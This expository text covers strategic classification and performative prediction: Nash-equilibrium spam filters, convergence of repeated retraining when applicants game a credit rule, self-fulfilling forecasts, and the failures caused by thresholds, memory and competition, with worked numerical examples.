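### How to find the equilibrium

Cournot adjustment, the obvious method for finding an equilibrium, can diverge from a game's only equilibrium even when just two players take turns. Suppose one player picks u to minimize u²/2 + 2uv, while the other picks v to minimize v²/2 − 2uv. The best responses are u = −2v and v = 2u, and the only equilibrium is at zero. Starting from u = 1, the players move to v = 2, u = −4, v = −8 and u = 16. The matrix for this game is positive definite, so the condition that guarantees a single equilibrium does not guarantee that alternating best responses will find it.

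The first algorithm that Brückner and colleagues use, a line search, moves both players only part of the way towards their best responses. It adds up how much the players could reduce their losses by switching to those responses, a total that is zero only at an equilibrium. It then shortens the step until this total falls enough.

In the example, if u = 1 and v = 0, the best responses are 0 and 2, and the possible savings total 2.5. Moving all the way to (0, 2), as Theocharis's firms would, raises the total to 10. Moving only one-fifth of the way, to (0.8, 0.4), lowers it to 2. Repeating such steps brings the players to zero.

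The second algorithm, the extragradient method, follows the slopes of the two cost functions instead of calculating full best responses. It takes a trial step, measures the slopes at the new point, and uses those slopes to move from the original point. With a step of one-fifth, the trial step from (1, 0) again leads to (0.8, 0.4), and the corrected step leads to (0.68, 0.24), which is closer to equilibrium. The full algorithm chooses its own step lengths.

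Both methods let the learner calculate the equilibrium in advance by simulating both players. They are not meant to describe how providers and spammers actually behave.

The calculations are large because the data generator chooses every feature of every training message, which comes to 160,000 numbers for 400 messages compressed to 400 numbers each. The line search usually needs only a few rounds, but each involves several optimisation problems, and the whole calculation took up to 150 times as long as fitting an ordinary filter. Each round of the extragradient method takes much less computation, but the method often needed several thousand rounds, and neither method was clearly faster.

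### Tests on old and new mail

Brückner and colleagues tested the filters on four collections of email, sorted by date. They used the oldest 2,000 messages for training, the next 2,000 for tuning, and the rest for testing. A typical training sample contained 200 spam and 200 genuine messages. They measured performance by the F-measure, which combines the share of blocked messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks, and equals 1 for a perfect filter.

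In one experiment with a simulated opponent, the learner calculated its equilibrium filter from one sample, and the data generator calculated its equilibrium changes from another. The table compares Nash logistic regression with ordinary logistic regression, which ignores the opponent.

| Collection | Messages | Period | Unchanged mail: ordinary / Nash | Altered mail: ordinary / Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
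| Email provider | 169,612 | 2007–2010 | 0.957 / 0.924 | 0.912 / 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 128,117 | 1999–2006 | 0.987 / 0.984 | 0.958 / 0.976 |
| Private mail | 108,178 | 2005–2010 | 0.961 / 0.944 | 0.903 / 0.912 |
| TREC 2007, a public test set | 75,496 | April–July 2007 | 0.980 / 0.979 | 0.955 / 0.961 |

The Nash filter did better on altered mail in every collection. On the provider's mail, it gained 0.013 if senders made the predicted changes but lost 0.033 if they did nothing, so it would be the better choice only if the changes were more than about 70% likely. On the mailing lists, a chance of about one in seven would be enough.

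In this experiment, the Nash filter's opponent behaves as the model assumes. The researchers could not be sure that real spammers play an equilibrium, so they also tested the filters on the later mail as it arrived. They divided each collection's test mail into 20 consecutive periods, which made 80 comparisons for each pair of filters. The table counts the periods in which the filter in the row was significantly better, then those in which it was significantly worse.

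| Filter | Against ordinary support vector machine | Against ordinary logistic regression | Against worst-case filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash support vector machine | 65–2 | 71–2 | 57–3 |
| Nash logistic regression | 57–8 | 59–5 | 57–5 |
| Worst-case filter | 20–30 | 29–19 | – |

The worst-case filter is trained against the most damaging deletion of up to 25 words from each spam message. It did worse than the ordinary support vector machine more often than it did better, which supports the argument that spammers do not try to do as much damage as possible. A support vector machine trained with the Nash version's loss curve but no opponent ranked last overall, so the curve alone does not explain the Nash filter's success.

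These results are good evidence that the Nash filters handled several years of changing mail better, but weaker evidence that spammers were playing the game. The spammers in these collections had never faced the filters under test, and some of the mail would have changed even without any filters. A filter that handles change well for any reason would do well in this test. On the TREC collection, which covers only about three months, the methods performed similarly, probably because the mail had hardly changed.

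The advantage also shrank as the training sample grew. On the provider's mail, the researchers tried samples of 50 to 3,200 messages and found the greatest benefit at small and medium sizes. Real providers train on millions of messages, and Brückner acknowledges that not all of his methods can be applied directly at that scale.

In one case in the 2009 experiments, Brückner and Scheffer gave the two sides more clearly different aims. They assumed that a provider could delete detected spam but had to store everything else, so it lost more by missing a large spam message than a small one. The spammer cared equally about every spam message. The Nash filter did better than all the others for almost every balance between saving storage and delivering genuine mail. When they left out these differences in losses, the Nash filter had no advantage over a filter that treated the two sides' losses as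 exact opposites, and it did slightly worse on public mail.

### Did the assumptions hold up?

Brückner and colleagues started their algorithms from random points to see whether they would reach the same equilibrium. They always did when λμ was large enough for the theorem to apply, and they still did when it was up to four times too small, so the theorem's condition is stricter than necessary for this mail. When λμ was smaller still, some runs failed to converge or headed for different equilibria.

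The model also lets honest senders alter their messages, though few people do this to get past a spam filter. The equilibrium was consistent with that behavior, as honest senders barely changed anything. In the provider's collection, Nash logistic regression predicted about 23 added and 31 deleted words per spam message, compared with about one of each per genuine message. Honest senders and the learner both benefit when genuine mail gets through, so honest senders have little reason to change their messages.

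Both players are supposed to know μ, the penalty for changing the mail, but the researchers could not estimate it from past mail. They hoped that the 2,000 tuning messages, which were newer than the training messages, would show how senders were changing. But μ had almost no effect on performance on those messages, even though it mattered for later mail. They settled on 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash support vector machine because those values generally worked well across many values of λ. The filters therefore succeeded with only a rough guess at μ. The researchers chose λ by its performance on the tuning messages rather than by the theorem, so the guarantee of a single equilibrium may not cover every filter they tested.

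### Playing the game again

Email filtering continues over many rounds, and Brückner and colleagues treat a learner who keeps refitting as playing the simultaneous game repeatedly. Brückner assumes that each side minimises its costs in the current round only. Spammers rent networks of hijacked computers for a single campaign and want that campaign to be profitable, and a provider can't accept a bad filter today to learn something useful for next year. He also avoided a game with long-term plans because testing it would require a real opponent for several rounds.

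Repeated play of this game differs from Cournot adjustment. In each play, both sides calculate the equilibrium for the current mail and play it immediately. A learner that only retrains does not calculate an equilibrium.

The equilibrium filter is still a stable rule if senders are always penalised for changes relative to the same natural version of their messages, as applicants are in the credit model. But retraining may not reach a stable rule even when only one exists, as the game with u and v shows. The 2009 and 2012 papers analyse the equilibrium, not the path that retraining would take.

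If the altered mail instead becomes the new starting point, even the equilibrium moves. In the example with one message and λ = μ = 1, the spammer cuts the sales talk from 8 to 7.6 in the first play. The second play measures the penalty for changing the message from 7.6, so the spammer cuts the sales talk to 7.3, and then to 6.9 in the third. Each penalty is small because it covers only the latest cut, and further plays would eventually remove the sales talk. A real spammer would stop well before that, because the damage to the sales pitch adds up over the plays.

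## When does repeated retraining settle on a stable rule?

Whether repeated retraining leads to a stable rule depends on how strongly the agents respond and how much they differ from one another. A small example with exact answers shows both effects.

### Borrowed savings

Suppose a bank predicts y, the amount an applicant will repay, from x, the applicant's savings. It measures savings in standard deviations from the average, so x has mean 0 and variance 1. When applicants report honestly, y = x + noise, where the noise has mean 0 and is unrelated to savings. The bank's rule predicts a + s × savings, a straight line with intercept a and slope s.

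Applicants want a high prediction and can borrow money from relatives for a few days to make their savings look larger. Raising savings by m costs m²/(2k), where k is higher for people whose relatives are richer or more willing to lend. The borrowed money raises the prediction by sm, so the applicant chooses m to maximize sm − m²/(2k). The marginal benefit of borrowing is s and the marginal cost is m/k, so the applicant borrows m = sk.

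The bank now sees savings of x + sk. To refit its line, it uses least squares, which sets the slope to the covariance of the feature and the outcome, divided by the variance of the feature. Suppose k has variance v across applicants and is unrelated to both savings and noise. Borrowed money then has no connection with repayment, so the covariance is still 1. The variance of the feature rises from 1 to 1 + vs², so the next slope is

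s′ = 1/(1 + vs²)

The next intercept is −s′s times the average k, which takes off the average effect of the borrowing.

If all applicants share the same k, then v = 0 and the slope never changes. The bank starts with a slope of 1 from honest data, and everyone borrows k. This inflates everyone's savings by k, so the refit lowers the intercept by k and leaves the slope at 1. Applicants respond only to the slope, so they borrow k again, and the next refit changes nothing. After the first refit, everyone gets the same prediction as if all had reported honestly, but an applicant who stopped borrowing would get a prediction k lower.

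When applicants differ in k, an intercept can't undo the manipulation. Suppose k is 1 for half of them and 3 for the other half, so v = 1. Under a slope of 1, an applicant who reports savings of 2 may have true savings of 1 and have borrowed 1, or true savings of −1 and have borrowed 3. Reported savings now predict repayment less well, so the bank halves the slope. Applicants then borrow half as much, reported savings become more informative, and the next refit raises the slope to 0.8.

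| Refit | Slope if v = 1 | Slope if v = 4 | Slope if v = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.862 | 0.910 |
| 3 | 0.610 | 0.252 | 0.131 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.798 | 0.879 |
| 5 | 0.653 | 0.282 | 0.139 |
| 6 | 0.701 | 0.759 | 0.866 |
| Stable slope | 0.682 | 0.500 | 0.418 |

A stable slope satisfies s = 1/(1 + vs²), or vs³ + s = 1. Because vs³ + s increases with s, exactly one slope satisfies this equation for every v. With v = 1, the stable slope is 0.682 and retraining converges to it, though the bank's predictions are then worse than they were on honest data. With v = 8, a stable slope still exists, but retraining approaches a cycle that alternates between 0.854 and 0.146.

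### Why the cycle starts at four

A higher current slope always leads to a lower slope after one refit and a higher slope after two. If retraining starts from 1, the highest slope a refit can produce, every second slope is no higher than the one two refits before it. Those slopes never rise and can't go below zero, so they approach a limit. The slopes in between never fall and can't exceed 1, so they approach a limit too. If the two limits are equal, retraining converges to the stable slope. Otherwise it approaches a two-step cycle between them.

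Call the two slopes of such a cycle p and q. Each produces the other, so

p + vpq² = 1 and q + vp²q = 1

Subtracting one equation from the other gives (p − q)(1 − vpq) = 0. Since p and q differ, pq must be 1/v, and putting this into the first equation gives p + q = 1. Two different numbers that sum to 1 have a product below ¼, so a cycle is possible only if v is greater than 4. For v up to 4, retraining always converges, though very slowly at exactly 4. When v is above 4, it ends in the cycle unless the bank starts at the stable slope.

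Near the stable slope, each refit multiplies a small deviation by −2(1 − s). With v = 1 this factor is −0.64, so the slope overshoots by less each time. With v = 8 it is −1.16, so small deviations grow. They can't grow forever, because every refitted slope lies between 0 and 1.

The limit of 4 is quite generous. Under the original slope of 1, the amounts borrowed have a standard deviation of √v and genuine savings have a standard deviation of 1, so the bank's rule cycles only if the standard deviation of borrowing is more than twice that of genuine savings. The same mechanism made spammers keep adding and dropping "syntax" in the spam simulation.

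### The general condition

Perdomo and colleagues study the same process for rules with any number of adjustable parameters. They write θ for the whole list of parameters, such as the intercept and slope, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once the learner has deployed that rule. The function D is the distribution map. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss from applying rule θ to a data point z, retraining chooses

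θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θₜ)

This is repeated risk minimization. The distribution map assigns each rule a fixed data distribution, regardless of earlier rules. The map can also describe changes in the data that don't come from deliberate manipulation. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which may then cause the default.

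The condition for convergence combines three numbers. The first is the sensitivity ε, the most the data can move when the rule moves by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other. In the savings example, changing the slope by 0.1 changes each applicant's borrowing by 0.1k, so ε is the average k.

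The other two describe the loss. Its gradient is the list of its slopes with respect to the rule's parameters. Strong convexity of γ means that the loss curves upwards everywhere by at least γ, so as the learner moves away from the best rule, the gradient grows by at least γ per unit of distance. Smoothness of β means that moving a data point by one unit changes the gradient by at most β. (Perdomo and colleagues also limit how fast the gradient changes with the rule, but their convergence proof for full retraining doesn't need this.)

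They prove that if ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable rule, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable rule by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to less than a thousandth of its initial value. If it is 0.9, the same reduction could take 66 rounds.

As in Cournot's duopoly, the factor combines the two sides' responses. The sensitivity ε limits how much the data change when the rule changes, and β/γ limits how much the learner changes the rule when the data change. If the product εβ/γ is below 1, a disturbance must shrink with each retraining.

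### Why the distance shrinks

To prove the theorem, take any two rules, θ and φ, and write ‖θ − φ‖ for the distance between them. Let G(θ) and G(φ) be the rules the learner fits to the data generated under θ and φ, respectively.

The two sets of data are at most ε‖θ − φ‖ apart. G(φ) is the best rule on φ's data, so the gradient at G(φ) is zero on that data. Replacing φ's data with θ's changes the gradient by at most β times the distance between them. The gradient at G(φ) on θ's data therefore has norm at most βε‖θ − φ‖.

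But the best rule for θ's data is G(θ), and the gradient grows by at least γ per unit of distance from it. At G(φ) the gradient must therefore be at least γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖. Putting the two limits together gives

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖

So one refit brings any two rules closer together whenever εβ/γ is below 1. Each refit then changes the rule by at most εβ/γ times as much as the previous one did, so the rules approach a limit, which is stable. There can't be two stable rules, because refitting would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together. This argument is Banach's fixed-point theorem. The full proof also covers the case where the best rule lies at the edge of the permitted range and the gradient there isn't zero.

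### Dropping the assumptions

Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for each assumption. In the simplest, which concerns sensitivity, a learner forecasts a single number θ, the outcome is 1 + εθ, and the loss is the squared error, for which β = γ. Retraining therefore sets each forecast to the latest outcome. If ε = 0.5, forecasts that start at 0 go to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and approach 2. If ε = 1, each outcome is one higher than the forecast, so the forecasts rise forever and no stable forecast exists. If ε = 2, a stable forecast exists at −1, but a learner that starts at 0 moves away from it, to 1, 3, 7 and 15.

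Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to settle even when the data barely respond to the rule. Suppose the loss is yθ, θ can be anything from −1 to 1, and the outcome y is 0.01θ. If the current rule is 1, the outcome is 0.01 and the loss is lowest at −1. The outcome then becomes −0.01 and the loss is lowest at 1. The only stable rule is 0, but the learner alternates between −1 and 1. Because the loss is a straight line in θ with slope y, it is lowest at one end of the range unless y is 0, and even a tiny change in y can move the learner to the other end if it changes the sign of y.

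The counterexample for smoothness uses a loss with a kink. The loss puts a heavy penalty on any rule whose product with the outcome is above −1, and among the remaining rules it favors those close to 1. The outcome is again a small multiple of the rule θ, say 0.1θ. A rule of 2 produces an outcome of 0.2, which makes −5 the best rule. That rule produces an outcome of −0.5, which makes 2 the best rule again, so retraining alternates between the two and never settles.

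If a small change in the rule can cause a large change in the data, there may be no stable rule. Suppose a learner forecasts the chance of a traffic jam, and drivers avoid the road if the forecast is ½ or more but otherwise crowd onto it and cause a jam. With retraining, the forecast alternates between 0 and 1, and no forecast in between is stable either.

These examples show that the condition ε < γ/β can't be relaxed in general, but it can be far too strict for a particular problem. If every applicant in the savings example has k = 3, the average is 3 and the bank needs only one correction. If half have k = 0.5 and half have k = 5.5, the average is again 3, but v is 6.25 and the slope ends up alternating between 0.8 and 0.2. Sensitivity is the same in both cases because a shift that all applicants share, which the intercept can remove, adds as much to it as a shift that scrambles their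 order.

The savings example doesn't strictly satisfy the theorem's assumptions. For one applicant, many lines give a perfect prediction, so the loss has a flat direction. Perdomo and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in their credit simulation by adding a penalty on large weights, which also helps the savings bank. If the bank minimises half the squared error plus (λ/2)s², the next slope is 1/(1 + λ + vs²). By the same algebra as before, cycles now require v to exceed 4(1 + λ)³. With λ = 1, the limit rises from 4 to 32, so the case with v = 8 settles at a slope of 0.341. However, the bank then makes less use of savings than its own data would justify.

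The credit simulation also shows that retraining can converge when ε is far above the theorem's limit, γ/β. The simulation used 18,357 loan records with ten features, three of which applicants could change. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues put γ/β at about 0.01 for this simulator. They set ε to 100, about ten thousand times the limit, and still found the stable rule by retraining until it converged. Failing the theorem's test is therefore weak evidence that retraining will fail. The simulated applicants follow a simple formula, however, so the result is no guide to how real borrowers behave.

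### Two sides moving at once

In the savings example with v = 1, the bank and the applicants are in Nash equilibrium when the slope is 0.682 and each applicant borrows 0.682k. A stable rule is part of a Nash equilibrium only if agents choose their data. If a high interest rate pushes a borrower into default, the rule may be stable, but the borrower hasn't chosen a best response.

So far the two sides have taken turns, and Theocharis's three firms showed that timing can decide whether a process converges. With a learner and a population of agents, it doesn't. Write L(d) for the learner's best rule given data d, and R(θ) for the agents' response to rule θ. When the sides take turns, each new rule is L(R(θ)), where θ is the rule before it. When both update at once, the learner responds to the last period's data while the agents respond to the last period's rule:

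θₜ₊₁ = L(dₜ) and dₜ₊₁ = R(θₜ)

Moving the first equation forward one period gives θₜ₊₂ = L(dₜ₊₁) = L(R(θₜ)). The rule in period 2 is the refit of the rule in period 0, the rule in period 3 is the refit of the rule in period 1, and so on. The even and odd periods therefore contain separate copies of the turn-taking process.

Suppose the savings bank starts with a slope of 0.3 while applicants are still reporting honestly, and v = 1. The slopes are then 0.3, 1, 0.917, 0.5, 0.543, 0.8, 0.772 and 0.610. The odd-numbered terms (0.3, 0.917, 0.543, 0.772) and the even-numbered terms (1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.610) form two sequences that both approach 0.682. Convergence takes twice as many periods, but the condition for it is the same. When v is above 4, the two sequences generally combine into a four-period cycle, with the slope high for two periods and then low for two.

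Theocharis's firms behave differently because they respond to one another, which the applicants don't do.

In *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms*, Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2025) restate the convergence theorem with the agents' best responses written out. They find that retraining settles on the same stable rule sooner when agents reason several steps ahead.

### Small steps and limited data

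Many learners adjust a rule gradually instead of refitting it from scratch. In repeated gradient descent, the learner takes one step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest on the current data, deploys the adjusted rule, and repeats with the new data. Perdomo and colleagues could prove convergence only under a stricter condition than for full retraining, which approaches ε < γ/(β + γ) as the steps become very small. When β = γ, the limit on ε is ½, compared with 1 for full retraining. They asked whether gradient descent needs the stricter condition, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that it does not. With a suitable step size, gradient descent converges whenever ε < γ/β. At or above that limit, for some problems, no choice of step sizes makes it converge.

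As with full retraining, a particular problem may still settle beyond the general limit. Suppose the savings bank has v = 8 but moves its slope only halfway towards the refitted value each time. The slopes are then 1, 0.56, 0.42 and 0.42, so the cycle between 0.854 and 0.146 disappears. Smaller steps help here because the bank was overshooting. They don't help the forecaster whose outcome is 1 + 2θ, because each increase in the forecast causes a larger increase in the outcome. Moving halfway from 0 gives forecasts of 0.5, 1.25 and 2.38, which grow more slowly than under full retraining but still never settle.

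So far we have assumed that the learner knows the entire distribution of the data, but real learners see only a limited number of cases. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining on samples gets close to the stable rule with high probability if ε is below half the usual limit and the samples are large enough. But the sample size their guarantee requires grows exponentially with the number of measurements. For credit records with ten features and an outcome, halving the permitted distance from the stable rule multiplies the required sample size by 2¹¹, or about 2,000.

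Mendler-Dünner and colleagues obtain a much better guarantee for small updates made one observation at a time. Under the usual limit on ε, a learner can adjust its rule after every applicant, deploy it immediately, and still converge. The average squared distance from the stable rule falls roughly in proportion to 1/k after k updates, as it would if the data never responded. A stronger response slows convergence because it reduces the useful curvature of the loss from γ to γ − εβ, which is almost zero close to the limit.

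They call this method greedy deployment and compare it with lazy deployment, where the learner makes many updates privately before it changes the public rule. To make the squared distance 100 times smaller, a greedy learner needs about 100 times as many observations and public rules. A lazy learner that collects observations in proportion to k² after its kth deployment needs only about 10 times as many public rules, but roughly 1,000 times as many observations. A bank that must test and explain every new rule may prefer lazy deployment.

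In experiments by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, greedy deployment did better when the data responded weakly to the learner's rule, and lazy deployment did better when the response was strong. They first had the learner estimate an average that its own estimate shifted, with sensitivities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 against a limit of 1. The credit simulator gave the same pattern. Greedy deployment did better with ε at 0.001, but with ε at 100 lazy deployment came closer to the stable rule for the same number of observations, even though it changed the public rule far less often.

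### Can a public forecast come true?

Economists had argued about an earlier version of this problem for decades. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because an influential forecast changes what people do, which makes the forecast wrong, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. A forecaster could allow for the reaction, but people would react to the corrected forecast too, and to every correction after that.

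Mendler-Dünner and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a traffic model. Suppose a trip normally takes 30 minutes and rain adds 10. For each minute the public forecast exceeds 30, enough drivers stay away to shorten the trip by half a minute. On a rainy day, a forecast of 40 minutes produces a trip of 35. Correcting the forecast to 35 produces a trip of 37.5, and correcting it again to 37.5 produces a trip of 36.25. A forecast of 36⅔ minutes produces a trip of the same length.

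Grunberg and Modigliani proved in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that, under broad conditions, there is a public forecast that is still correct after people react to it. They studied prices. Herbert Simon made the same argument that year about election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the expected winner or the underdog. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows a public forecast p, with both between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, meaning it has no jumps, then at least one forecast satisfies R(p) = p.

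A graph of R shows why, with forecasts from 0 to 1 along the bottom and outcomes from 0 to 1 up the side. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Outcomes can't be below 0 or above 1, so the curve for R starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. An unbroken curve between those points has to meet the diagonal somewhere. With several forecasts at once, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

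The proof doesn't provide a way to find the forecast. If drivers in the traffic model react three times as strongly, a forecast of 34 minutes comes true, but repeated correction moves the forecast further from 34, starting at 40 and going to 25, 47.5 and then 13.75. The philosopher Roger Buck had thought the 1954 theorem was about a series of corrected forecasts that eventually catches up with the public's reactions. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that he had misunderstood it.

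In their approach, the forecaster works out the reaction in advance and publishes the correct number the first time. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster must know the whole function R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and so may never find the correct forecast even if it exists. A retraining learner only has to see what happened under its last rule, but it needs a stronger condition to guarantee that it reaches a stable rule.

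Perdomo and colleagues prove a counterpart of the 1954 result for decision rules. If the loss is continuous and convex and the permitted rules form a closed, bounded and convex set, a stable rule exists for any finite sensitivity ε, but convergence requires ε to be small.

A stable rule may not exist in richer settings. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied an economy of people trading under uncertainty. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

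Random forecasts can avoid some of these failures. In the traffic-jam example, no single forecast is right, because a jam occurs exactly when the forecast is below ½. But if the learner tosses a coin each day to choose between forecasting 0.49 and 0.51, jams occur on half the days, and the average forecast is also ½. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves a more general result. A learner can efficiently find random forecasts that match outcomes on average, both overall and across a wide range of groups and forecast values, even if the response has jumps. It doesn't need to know the response function, because it can learn from the outcome after each forecast. These forecasts may still be of little use, since some of them explain none of the variation in outcomes.

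The result covers forecasts that change outcomes but not features. For example, a predicted risk of heart disease can lead to treatment but can't change a patient's smoking history. An applicant who borrows savings changes a feature, so the bank can't rely on this method.

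## Which realistic features stop retraining from settling?

The convergence theorem for retraining applies to a single learner whose data respond smoothly to its latest rule and to nothing else. Real lenders and colleges rarely meet these conditions. Most have to make yes-or-no decisions, their applicants remember earlier rules and compete with one another, other institutions judge the same people, and some learners label their own data. Any of these features can stop retraining from settling. There may be no stable rule, there may be many, or there may be one that retraining moves away from.

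### Yes or no

Suppose a bank scores applicants from 0 to 10, with equally many at every score, and an applicant's chance of repaying is a tenth of their natural score. If nobody manipulates their score, the bank makes the fewest mistakes by accepting scores of 5 or more. Now suppose applicants are willing to raise their scores by as much as 2 points to get a loan, which makes them no likelier to repay. A score just below 5 still gets no loan, so everyone with a natural score between 3 and 5 moves to exactly 5, and nobody else moves. The bank then sees a spike at 5 and no applicants between 3 and 5.

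Only 40% of the applicants in the spike will repay, so the bank raises its threshold to just above 5. Applicants raise their scores to meet it, and the spike now contains slightly better ones. The threshold stops rising at 6, where the spike contains applicants with natural scores from 4 to 6, half of whom repay. Raising the threshold further would not help, and lowering it into the empty stretch would change nothing. The same is true of every threshold from 6 to 7, so the bank has many stable rules.

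*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) shows that the stable thresholds all disappear if even a tiny share of applicants never change their data. Suppose 10% of the bank's applicants are honest in this way. Under a threshold of 6, the honest applicants between 4 and 6 stay where they are, and those above 5 will probably repay. The bank can accept them by lowering its threshold to 5. On its current data, this lets in no additional strategic applicants, because those from that range have already moved to 6. But once the threshold is 5, strategic applicants gather there and the bank starts raising its threshold again. If the bank adjusts its threshold in steps of 0.01, the threshold climbs to 5.97, drops to 5 and repeats this cycle forever.

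For thresholds on a single feature, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that such a mixed population has no stable rule, even if stability only requires that no small adjustment improves the rule. With retraining, the threshold swings between the best one for honest data and a higher one. The swing is widest when almost everyone is strategic. In the example, it shrinks to between 5 and 5.83 if half the applicants are honest. In their simulation of 100,000 people, retraining settled when everyone was strategic but oscillated widely when even a tiny share were not.

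Letting manipulation costs vary between applicants does not solve the problem, because an applicant's cost affects only whether they move, not where. The spike and the gap remain, although real data often have neither. Jagadeesan and colleagues point to FICO scores from 2003, which showed no break at 620, a common cutoff for the best loan rates. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did jump at the pass mark, but only because teachers raised borderline scores, and the jump disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012.

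One proposed fix is to model each agent as aiming at the threshold plus its own random error. Some agents overshoot and others fall short, so the spike of agents at the threshold spreads out and the data change smoothly with the rule. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, moving the threshold by 0.1 changes at most a tenth of the data. This restores at least one locally stable rule, whatever the share of honest agents. At such a rule, the error rate on the data the rule produces is at a local minimum or at least flat. The proof does not show that retraining will find such a rule, but in the simulation the noise greatly reduced the oscillations.

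### When the data have a memory

So far, the same rule has always produced the same data. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the rule. A stable outcome then consists of a rule that is optimal on the data and data that stay the same while the rule is in force.

One example from Brown and colleagues adds memory to the forecasting problem in which the outcome is 1 + εθ, where θ is the forecast. The outcome becomes 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the previous outcome. A retraining learner always forecasts the previous outcome, so θ equals d and each new outcome is 1 + 2εd. If ε = 0.4, the forecasts approach 5. If ε = 0.6, forecasts that start at 1 go to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37 and keep rising without limit. Without memory, they would settle at 2.5. Brown and colleagues allow only forecasts of 1 or more, and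 no stable forecast exists in that range once ε reaches ½.

Their theorem guarantees that exactly one stable pair exists and that retraining converges to it if ε < γ/(β + γ), where ε limits how far the new data can move per unit change in either the rule or the old data. When β = γ, ε must be below ½, compared with 1 for data without memory, and the example shows that this stricter limit is necessary.

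In that example, the memory adds to the total response, but memory can steady retraining if it replaces part of the response. In the traffic model with strongly reacting drivers, each correction moves the forecast further from 34 minutes, the only forecast that would come true. Suppose habit makes each day's travel time the average of the previous day's time and the time the new forecast alone would produce. If the forecast and the previous day's time are both 40 minutes, the next forecasts are 32.5, 34.4 and 33.9, and they converge to 34.

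This kind of averaging does not always help retraining settle. In an early version of their paper, Brown and colleagues simulated loan applicants whose data kept 30% of the previous round's distribution. When manipulation was easy, retraining fell into a periodic pattern that did not appear in the same simulation without memory.

### When a rule changes the cost of gaming

A rule can also affect later data by changing the cost of manipulation. When American colleges made admission tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand for test preparation fell and applicants spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) uses this case to motivate a model with two years of admissions.

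The university knows what manipulation costs this year but has only a range for next year, and that range depends on the weights it chooses now. It looks for the rule that minimises this year's loss plus the worst loss that costs in next year's range could cause. It calculates that worst loss on the assumption that it will see next year's costs before choosing next year's rule.

Alhanouti and colleagues tested this on simulated applicants with two features, SAT admission test score and number of extracurricular activities, both based on national statistics. The table compares the university's rule with one that ignores the effect on future costs.

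| Per 100 applicants | Rule that ignores future costs | Rule that plans for them |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes, first year | 25.9 | 26.8 |
| Mistakes, second year | 23.7 | 7.4 |
| Manipulations, first year | 33.8 | 37.0 |
| Manipulations, second year | 18.3 | 2.5 |

The university that plans ahead accepts slightly more mistakes in the first year because its weights make both features more expensive to manipulate in the second. The size of the gain depends on the numbers the researchers chose for how weights affect costs. A university that misjudged the market for coaching could gain much less.

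Two years are too few to show whether retraining would settle, but the savings bank example illustrates what could happen. Each refit there changes the slope from s to 1/(1 + vs²), where v is the variation in applicants' ability to borrow. Suppose that short-term cash lenders set up wherever savings counted heavily the year before, making v 20 times the square of the previous year's slope. After two years at a slope of 1, the slope does not settle over the next seven refits: 0.05, 0.96, 0.96, 0.06, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.06.

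The bank now goes through a three-year cycle instead of a two-year one. Savings have to count heavily for two years, the first to attract the lenders and the second for applicants to borrow enough to spoil the data. The bank then almost ignores savings, the lenders leave, and the cycle starts again. There is still a stable slope of 0.48, but retraining does not reach it.

### Competing for places

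If a college has a fixed number of places, applicants affect one another even when the college never changes how it scores them. In *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, Sahoo and Wager (2022) study a college that fixes its weights on grades and test scores and admits the top-scoring share of applicants each year. The admission threshold is whatever score fills the places. Applicants are myopic, an assumption for which Sahoo and Wager cite Cournot. They see last year's threshold and decide how hard to work, though luck also affects their results.

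Suppose every applicant has a natural score of 3 and there are places for half of them. A place is worth 1, and raising the expected score by m costs 0.1m². Scores also include a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If last year's threshold was 3, applicants aim for 3.9 to be fairly safe. They all do this, so the median score rises to 3.9, which becomes the new threshold. In the following years the threshold rises to 4.6, 5.1 and 5.6. Once it reaches 5.6, the best target above it is about 6, which would cost 0.88 for a 78% chance of a place. The cost exceeds the expected benefit of 0.78, so everyone stops trying and the threshold falls back to 3.

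This college has no equilibrium threshold. Applicants would aim exactly at last year's threshold only if it were 7, but reaching 7 costs 1.6, which is more than a place is worth.

Retraining settles when luck has a larger effect on scores. With a standard deviation of 1.6, the threshold goes from 3 to 4.0, then 4.2, and settles at about 4.25. Applicants can no longer count on passing by aiming just above the threshold, so they react less to small changes in it. Competition still leaves them worse off, because everyone works to raise their score by 1.25 points and half are rejected, the same share as if nobody had made the effort.

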